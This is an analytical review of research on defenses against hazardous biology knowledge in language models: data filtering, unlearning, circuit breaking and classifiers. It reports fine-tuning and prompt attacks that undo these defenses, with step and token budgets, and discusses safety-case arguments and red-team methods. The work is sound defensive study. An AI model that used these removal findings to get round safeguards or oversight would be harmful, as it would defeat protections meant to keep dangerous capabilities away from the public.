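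Deeb and Roger also define complete removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training data said so. If unlearning removes the date, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two dates the model had originally learned. A model that never read the date, and can't infer it from anything else, meets this condition automatically. Data filtering aims for that.

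The attacker's task therefore depends on whether the model's knowledge is suppressed or missing. Suppression covers a whole subject at once, so loosening it for some facts tends to loosen it for the rest. When the facts are missing, there is no suppression to undo, and the attacker has to find text that contains them and train the model on it. Training such a model on 628 dates will teach it only those 628 dates.

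Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on facts a model learned in an extra round of fine-tuning can make unlearning look more durable than it is for facts from the main training phase. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so results on that benchmark may be a poor guide to how long the suppression of real biology knowledge would last.

### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

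O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on the biology papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. They went through the papers twice, using 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as the best defenses added after training, which other researchers had consistently undone within several hundred steps or fewer.

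They then repeated the attack with harmless encyclopedia text. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but the circuit-broken models' scores rose quickly, with or without latent adversarial training (LAT). General encyclopedia articles contain little specialist virology, so most of the rise must have come from knowledge already in the weights. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) had earlier found a similar effect in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, where training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance after unlearning with RMU or another method.

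O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 steps is a great deal of protection, calling it "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. Ten thousand steps was also only the largest budget they tried, and they expect other attacks could do better.

They are more hopeful that the training text will be hard to get. Based on what it cost to build the WMDP benchmark and its datasets, they estimate that a good collection might take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. A collection of truly hazardous material should be even harder to assemble. But they concede that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling a collection relates to how much a model learns from it.

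A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimates that one such attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models would cost about $50 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The paper also describes training protein models without viral proteins and then fine-tuning them on the omitted sequences. Restoring the lost performance of the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, took $47 to $79 of computing time. The filter had worked as intended before the fine-tuning, but it gave little protection against someone who had the missing data.

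### How much longer does filtering last than RMU?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, their example of an unlearning method. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

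Before the attack, RMU looked much stronger than filtering because the RMU model predicted medical text far worse than the filtered models did. Most of that gap disappeared almost as soon as the attack began.

Document filtering had a larger advantage over RMU in an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, who removed biology knowledge from 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. The attacker needed 13 million tokens to undo RMU and 85 million to undo a filter that removed only biology articles. A stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, took 92 million tokens to undo. Shilov and colleagues' own method, which confines the knowledge to certain weights and then deletes those weights, also took 92 million.

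Across these two experiments, filtering lasted between 1.5 and 13 times as long as RMU, and the choice of filter matters as much as the decision to filter. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing individual medical words from the training text lasted almost nine times as long as removing whole documents, probably because the document filter left so many medical words behind.

As Rathi and Radford's models grew, undoing either defense took a smaller share of the computation used for pretraining (the main training phase). RMU weakened faster than filtering, so the gap between them widened. The protein models showed the opposite trend for filtering, with larger models needing a larger share of their original training tokens to recover. The trends may differ partly because the protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. The total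 computation needed to attack the protein models also rose with size, from less than 0.5 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Besides withholding medical text from training, Glarou and Jaggi trained their models against some of it, using a method they call DETER. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the top ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting that text.

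Gradient ascent tends to badly damage a model when a developer applies it after training. Here, ordinary training continued between the suppression steps and preserved the model's other abilities. In the largest model, the loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than in an unfiltered model. The damage was greater in biology, the closest subject the model was supposed to keep, but much smaller than in medicine.

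The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level. RMU has higher figures than document filtering, unlike in Rathi and Radford's results, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
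| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER lasted just over 20 times as long as filtering alone and nearly 14 times as long as filtering with RMU. Its advantage grew with every increase in size, while RMU's stayed about the same.

DETER's advantage was not visible before the attack. In the largest model, RMU had raised the loss on medical questions by more than DETER had (4.69 against 4.09). An optimizer keeps running averages of its past updates, and DETER uses separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi used shared averages instead, the suppression looked much stronger at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Strong suppression before an attack is therefore not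 evidence that a defense will last.

The attacks use little text, as Glarou and Jaggi point out. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 0.010% of the largest model's training data, and filtering alone failed after about a short novel's worth of text. On medical questions, DETER's lead over token removal had also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material, so the trend may not continue in larger models or hold for other subjects.

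Filtering lasted for 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, 85 million in Shilov and colleagues', and 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues', but the experiments used different standards for when the defense had failed. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so a filtered model that trains on medical papers can catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had already trained on the kind of article used in the attack, which made it harder to match. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to biology questions, which depend more on particular facts. The ratio between two defenses in one experiment is therefore much more informative than a comparison of token counts across experiments.

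### Circuit breaking in broader comparisons

Che and colleagues used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting models both through the prompt and by tampering with the models themselves. None of their fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio and the MT-Bench score, which measures conversation quality. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

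| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after the best tampering attack | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 64% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking had the best balance of low biology scores and preserved ability before any attack, but the attacker regained 40 of the 44 points that circuit breaking had removed. With RMU, the attacker regained 31 of 44 points. A single step of the attack raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR resisted the attack, but it had left the model barely able to converse.

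Five of the eight methods in the table ended with a lower biology score than circuit breaking after the best tampering attack, although most of those differences were only a point or two. O'Brien and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that circuit breaking was the best available defense against tampering, but the table doesn't really support that.

Che and colleagues mainly wanted to show that tampering is a useful test even for models whose weights stay private, because fine-tuning can be a harsher test than the model will face in use. On 64 of the 65 models they tested, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The same was true of 60 models when they compared fine-tuning with a separate set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which the researchers building the defenses had not seen. A provider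 can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve.

That estimate may be far too cautious for circuit breaking. The best prompt attack on the RR model reached only 28%, while tampering reached 66%. If stronger prompt attacks don't close most of that gap, a provider that relied on the fine-tuning figure would reject a defense that works reasonably well for its own customers.

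Other tests measure refusal of harmful requests rather than biology knowledge. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, including the circuit-breaking and LAT versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. They searched for the most damaging settings of each attack and discarded any result where the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by more than 10%, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. They scored answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

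Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues report that only two of the released defenses brought even partial improvements, and neither was circuit breaking or LAT. A later method that builds on circuit breaking lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but its average against malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 but cut general knowledge from about 45% to 18%.

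Some defenses work if the attacker stops early. When Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful, one defense tuned against that attack reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of that defense kept the score below 0.82 on any model. Testing only the weaker attack could therefore have made the defense look much more effective than it was.

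In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defenses to four models, fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, and measured its harmfulness at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

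One defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the attack made a model harmful only by damaging its general ability. But most of the defenses only delayed the attack. Zloczower and colleagues say this happens because the developer commits to a defense before release and the attacker then decides how long to train. More training by the developer can't fix that, because the attacker can always respond by training more.

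The explanation also fits circuit breaking well, though it was not one of the six. The rerouting loss changes harmful representations while the developer trains the model, but after release nothing in the weights penalizes an update that changes them back.

### What remains when the passage is in the prompt

Suppose a developer adds circuit breaking to a filtered model. An attacker who has a passage containing the answer needs only enough fine-tuning to remove the suppression, and doesn't have to teach the model the missing knowledge.

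O'Brien and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, report long budgets for filtering. These are all measurements of $B_k$, so they don't show how long a model will keep failing to use a supplied document.

The difficulty of collecting training text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to slow attackers, also matters much less here. Free encyclopedia articles were enough to undo circuit breaking on closed-book questions. After that, the attacker needs only the passage relevant to the question, whereas retraining a filtered model would take a whole collection of papers.

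$B_s$ for supplied text is still uncertain. Che and colleagues' 16 steps and the quick failure on encyclopedia text both come from closed-book tests, in which the model had to recall the answer. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning restored the ability to use abstracts, but not the minimum number of steps needed. Reading an answer from supplied text is easier than recalling it, so this ability might return sooner. Repeating the open-book test at intervals during harmless fine-tuning would settle the question, and EleutherAI has released the models.

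A provider that keeps its weights private but lets customers fine-tune its model could apply circuit breaking again after each customer's training, then repeat the open-book test before putting the model into service. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have this option. Restoring the defense, like removing it, would take little compute, since Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaking run took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

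For open weights, the most promising idea is suppression that takes longer to remove, which DETER might provide. Training against medical text throughout pretraining could leave a model bad at reading such text as well as recalling it, much as RMU left models unable to read about the authors they had been trained to forget. If so, the protection might last for about two million tokens of training instead of a few steps. But Glarou and Jaggi did not give their models any passages to read, and an attacker might restore a model's ability to read a medical paper long before it has learned the medicine it missed.

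Very thorough filtering might also help. O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained with whole documents filtered out but could still follow a biology abstract. A model trained with token removal has hardly ever seen a medical word, and might not understand an abstract full of them. This would protect against supplied text until someone taught the model the vocabulary. An attacker could try to get around this by adding a glossary to the prompt, as in Shumailov and colleagues' tiger example. Whether a model could learn that much from its context probably depends on how capable it is. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so even a clear failure by that model would be weak evidence about the much larger models that people now download.

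## Can a claim that a model is incapable of harm rest on these defenses?

These defenses can support a claim that a model is incapable of harm only in a narrow case. A developer who has filtered the training data can argue that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, but the argument holds only while nobody gives the model the missing documents. Circuit breaking can make a model fail even when it has the documents. But a developer who relies on that failure is arguing that a safeguard stops the model, and has to show how hard the safeguard is to bypass.

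### Two kinds of safety argument

A safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The practice formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the level of safety the system must reach, for example less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments give reasons to think the system reaches that level, and the evidence supports those reasons. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the system and how.

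Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. According to Buhl and colleagues, the main criticism of safety cases is that they can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer can make, including inability and control arguments. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot do the harmful task "even absent any safeguards", while in a control argument the claim is only that it cannot do so "given existing safeguards". For example, a restaurant can make an inability argument if a model never learned its secret sauce recipe, but needs a control argument if the model knows the recipe and refuses to reveal it. Google DeepMind uses the same two categories for misuse in *An Approach to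 Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of harm once tests show that, without safeguards, it gives meaningful help with a harmful task.

### Which argument does each defense support?

A low closed-book score supports an inability argument for a system that has no access to the relevant documents. Few systems meet that condition, because almost every chat model accepts pasted text and many can search the web. The developer would therefore have to argue that users cannot get the documents, which is a claim about the world rather than the model. That claim is false for anything in a journal, and even if it is true for unpublished research, it can become false once someone publishes the work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*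 describes the safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system, and a case that depends on documents being unavailable would need the same upkeep.

Goemans and colleagues also set a demanding standard for testing inability. At its strictest, evaluators give the model tools such as a web browser and fine-tune it before they conclude that it cannot do a task. The standard was written for cyberattacks, but the reasoning also applies to biology. By this standard, an open-book test is an ordinary part of the evaluation, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained do not pass that test.

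Adding circuit breaking lowers the open-book score but doesn't support the inability argument, which concerns what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. Because circuit breaking is part of the weights, a developer could correctly say that the model as released is unable to use the passage. But fine-tuning restores that ability, so the developer is still relying on a safeguard, even though it is inside the model.

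O'Brien and colleagues write that if a model resists many kinds of tampering, this is strong evidence that it lacks the internal machinery for a harmful behavior, so filtering could help support an inability argument for a closed-weight model. This is reasonable for knowledge stored in the weights. But tampering tests whether facts are hidden in the weights, and a model that receives those facts in a prompt doesn't need to have them stored.

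| Filtered biology model | Test results | Argument they support |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant documents available | Low closed-book score | Inability |
| Documents available | High open-book score | Neither |
| Documents available, circuit breaking added, private weights | Low open-book score | Control, if the defense also withstands attacks through the prompt |
| Documents available, circuit breaking added, downloadable weights | Low open-book score until someone fine-tunes the model | Neither, against anyone who can fine-tune |

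OpenAI judged a whole system instead of a bare model when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent could browse the web, run code and read files from connected services such as Google Drive. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help.

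### Two layers that each fail 10% of the time

Control arguments usually rest on several defenses. Suppose a provider tests a circuit breaker and a text classifier on 1,000 harmful requests, each with a document attached, and each defense fails on 100 of them. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{breaker fails}) \times P(\text{classifier fails} \mid \text{breaker fails}).$$

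Suppose a circuit breaker and a classifier are each tested alone on the same 1,000 harmful requests, and each misses 10%. If the failures are independent, the classifier also misses 10 of the 100 requests that beat the circuit breaker, so the combined failure rate is 1%. If it misses 40 of those 100, the combined rate is 4%. If it misses all 100, the combined rate is still 10%, and the second defense has added nothing. The separate rates are compatible with all of these results, so a provider has to test the defenses together.

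Some pairs of defenses are more likely than others to fail on the same text. A circuit breaker and a probe both depend on how the model represents a text internally, so a passage that the model represents in an unusual way might get past both. A separate language model used as a classifier doesn't depend on those representations and may make different mistakes, though it could miss the same passages if the developer trained it on the same examples as the other two.

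Filtering the training data almost always fails against a supplied passage, so combining it with a circuit breaker that fails 10% of the time still gives a failure rate of about 10%. But filtering could help indirectly. Rathi and Radford believe that future advanced models trained on filtered data would have to do more of their reasoning about the missing subject in writing before they answer. If they are right, a classifier that reads this reasoning would have much more evidence and would fail less often. This applies only where a provider can read the reasoning.

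Percentages also mislead because attackers choose their requests and can try again. If 1% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Clymer and colleagues therefore propose measuring how long it takes to get harmful answers from the model. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people the developer pays to get around the safeguards) tries to obtain answers. The developer records how many requests each person fulfills over time. It tests some safeguards separately. For instance, it bans no accounts during the main test, but adds the time that replacing a banned account would have taken.

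This method would work for supplied text if the red team had the documents. A team that asks short questions from memory would tell the developer little about a user who attaches a research paper, and the resulting curves could make the system look much safer than it is.

### What the scores measure

Either kind of argument is only as good as the test it relies on. Goemans and colleagues accept a stand-in task only if a model's failure on it implies that the real danger is absent. Multiple-choice questions are a weak stand-in, because someone who wants help with a harmful project needs explanations, and these questions only test whether the model can pick the right answer.

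For data filtering, multiple-choice and written-answer tests agree fairly well. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and a judging model rated their written answers to consumers' health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

A multiple-choice test can make circuit breaking look weaker than it is. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tried to restore a hidden ability in a circuit-broken model by editing its activations. They recovered 89% of the ability when they took the highest-scoring answer letter as the model's answer. But much of the text that the model wrote was incoherent, and when they counted only coherent answers, the recovery was 35%. Circuit breaking disrupts text as the model generates it, so a test that uses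 only a single token may never trigger the disruption.

Supplying dangerous material in the prompt doesn't always restore a model's ability to use it. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models failed multiple-choice questions even with the relevant abstract in the prompt. But multiple-choice scores can understate what a model can reveal. The RMU-treated model that Lee and colleagues tested sometimes gave away practical detail even though nearly all its written answers were wrong.

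A developer also needs to count refusals and wrong answers separately. A refusal is no evidence of inability, because a model can refuse to do something it does well. A model might answer wrongly because it lacks the fact, because a safeguard disrupted it, or because it misread the passage. Clymer and colleagues' red-team test grades each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards, so a refusal and a useless wrong answer both score 0. That grade is right for estimating risk, but a developer arguing that the model is incapable would need to know which of the two occurred.

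### How much help does the model add?

If someone already has a dangerous document, the model may not matter much, as O'Brien and colleagues argue in the case of search tools. But that person may not be able to use the document without help, and a model can help by explaining unfamiliar terms, identifying missing steps and answering follow-up questions.

Both arguments are about time and skill, and Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" that puts them on one scale. It combines estimates of how long a novice would need to succeed and how many people would be willing to spend that long. The developer does this calculation for a world with the AI system and a world without it, then takes the difference.

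As a harmless example with invented numbers, suppose a hobbyist wants to repair an antique clock and has its manual. The repair takes 40 hours alone, 38 with a model that only finds the right page, and 15 with a model that explains the manual and diagnoses the fault. If 10 of 100 such hobbyists would be willing to spend 40 hours and 50 would be willing to spend 15, the first model barely changes the number of repaired clocks, while the second raises it from 10 to 50.

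Suppose the provider adds safeguards. If getting around them takes 30 hours, using the second model takes 45 hours in total, and the hobbyist is better off working alone. But if someone shares a way around them that takes ten minutes, the safeguards hardly matter.

When the material is supplied, the model's measured contribution depends on the comparison, so the hobbyist without a model must also have the manual. Otherwise the calculation counts the manual's help as the model's, and the model looks more dangerous than it is. The opposite mistake is to test only lookup, as the open-book questions did, and conclude that the model adds little.

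Filtering probably reduces somewhat how much help the model adds, even when the document is present. A model that knows nothing else about the subject is less likely to spot an error in the document or fill a gap. The unfiltered model's slight lead on the open-book questions fits this, although the questions were too easy to show how large the difference might be on a harder task.

The open-book test had no human participants. Goemans and colleagues recommend experiments with people, including a comparison group that uses only internet search, and warn that volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. An experiment on supplied text could give three groups the same manual for a harmless task. One group would work without a model, one with a filtered model, and one with an unfiltered model. If the group with the filtered model did no better than the group without a model, a developer could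 argue that the filtered model adds little even with the document in its context, and would have less need of a circuit breaker.

### Giving restricted knowledge to trusted users

Providers have a reason to want models that can use supplied text, because O'Brien and colleagues' proposed database for trusted users depends on that ability. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, while everyone else would get a model that lacks knowledge of the subject.

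The proposal protects only material that is in the database and nowhere else. Anyone, trusted or not, can paste a published paper into the prompt. The proposal therefore works best for material that is hard to obtain. The provider also has to check who its users are and accept that a trusted user might leak what they see.

Rathi and Radford prefer two models, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. Training and running several large models is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to get nearly the same result. The method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module is active and always updated, while the shared part of the model is updated only some of the time. Modules for other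 subjects stay off. After training, the provider can switch the virology module on for a hospital and leave it out for everyone else.

The first tests of GRAM used children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted subjects. A model scored 0.6 on a topic if it predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With the relevant module on, GRAM averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. With the module for one topic off, GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic and the filtered model scored 0.65. In later experiments with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, GRAM again matched filtering closely, using one training run instead of five.

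GRAM makes trusted access cheaper to provide, but it has the same weakness as filtering. A model without its virology module behaves much like one trained on data with virology filtered out, and such a model can probably still use a virology paper that someone pastes into its context. The provider would still need a way to stop untrusted users from pasting one in.

Anthropic already separates its users by changing the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In Goemans and colleagues' terms, this is a control argument, because the public version has the same underlying abilities.

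### What providers add outside the weights

A provider that runs its own model can check the supplied document before the model answers, and check the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system of this kind, with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checked only the answer, so it could miss dangerous content in an attachment. If a user supplies a secret sauce recipe and asks which ingredient to change, a classifier can't tell from the answer "use twice as much of the third one" what the recipe is.

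*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) replaced this with a classifier that judges each answer together with the whole conversation, which includes whatever "the third one" refers to. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system also uses a probe on the model's internal activations. The final version needed a fortieth of the compute of the conversation-reading classifier alone, and it refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic.

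In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This result is much better than one would expect from a defense in the weights, given the published attacks on circuit breakers. It is also narrow, because an attack that worked on only a few of the questions would not have counted as a success.

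The probes that Google runs on Gemini so far check only the user's input, including any pasted document, and not what the model does with it. Kramár and colleagues suggest probing the model's output in future work. Training the probes directly on long inputs also cost more than ten times as much for similar accuracy.

Classifiers block some harmless work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its biology and cybersecurity classifiers were deliberately cautious and would sometimes block harmless requests, and that it hoped to reduce these errors. A provider can loosen a classifier after release without changing the model, but fixing a circuit breaker that garbles harmless virology papers requires new weights.

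No developer appears to report relying on circuit breaking, latent adversarial training or unlearning to stop a model from using dangerous material in its context. The closest statement is about trained behavior in general. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports safer responses than from an earlier model in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. That context could include a supplied document or earlier turns of a conversation, and OpenAI doesn't distinguish between the two there.

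OpenAI also does not rely on the model's behavior alone. In a September 2026 account of its preparations for Astra, it lists trained refusals as one layer of defense, alongside classifiers around the model and later analysis to find abuse. With GPT-5.6, it had already added classifiers that read internal activations to detect cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues write that current techniques for training models to reject harmful requests "are not robust enough" to suffice.

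A developer that releases a model's weights cannot use any of these outer layers. Clymer and colleagues' argument also depends on the developer noticing new attacks and responding in time, with one month as their example, and they exclude open-weight models from it. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take such a model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore make only two claims about supplied text that don't depend on a removable safeguard: that attackers cannot get the documents, and that a person who has them gains little from the model. Both could be true of a particular subject, but a low closed-book score is not evidence for either.
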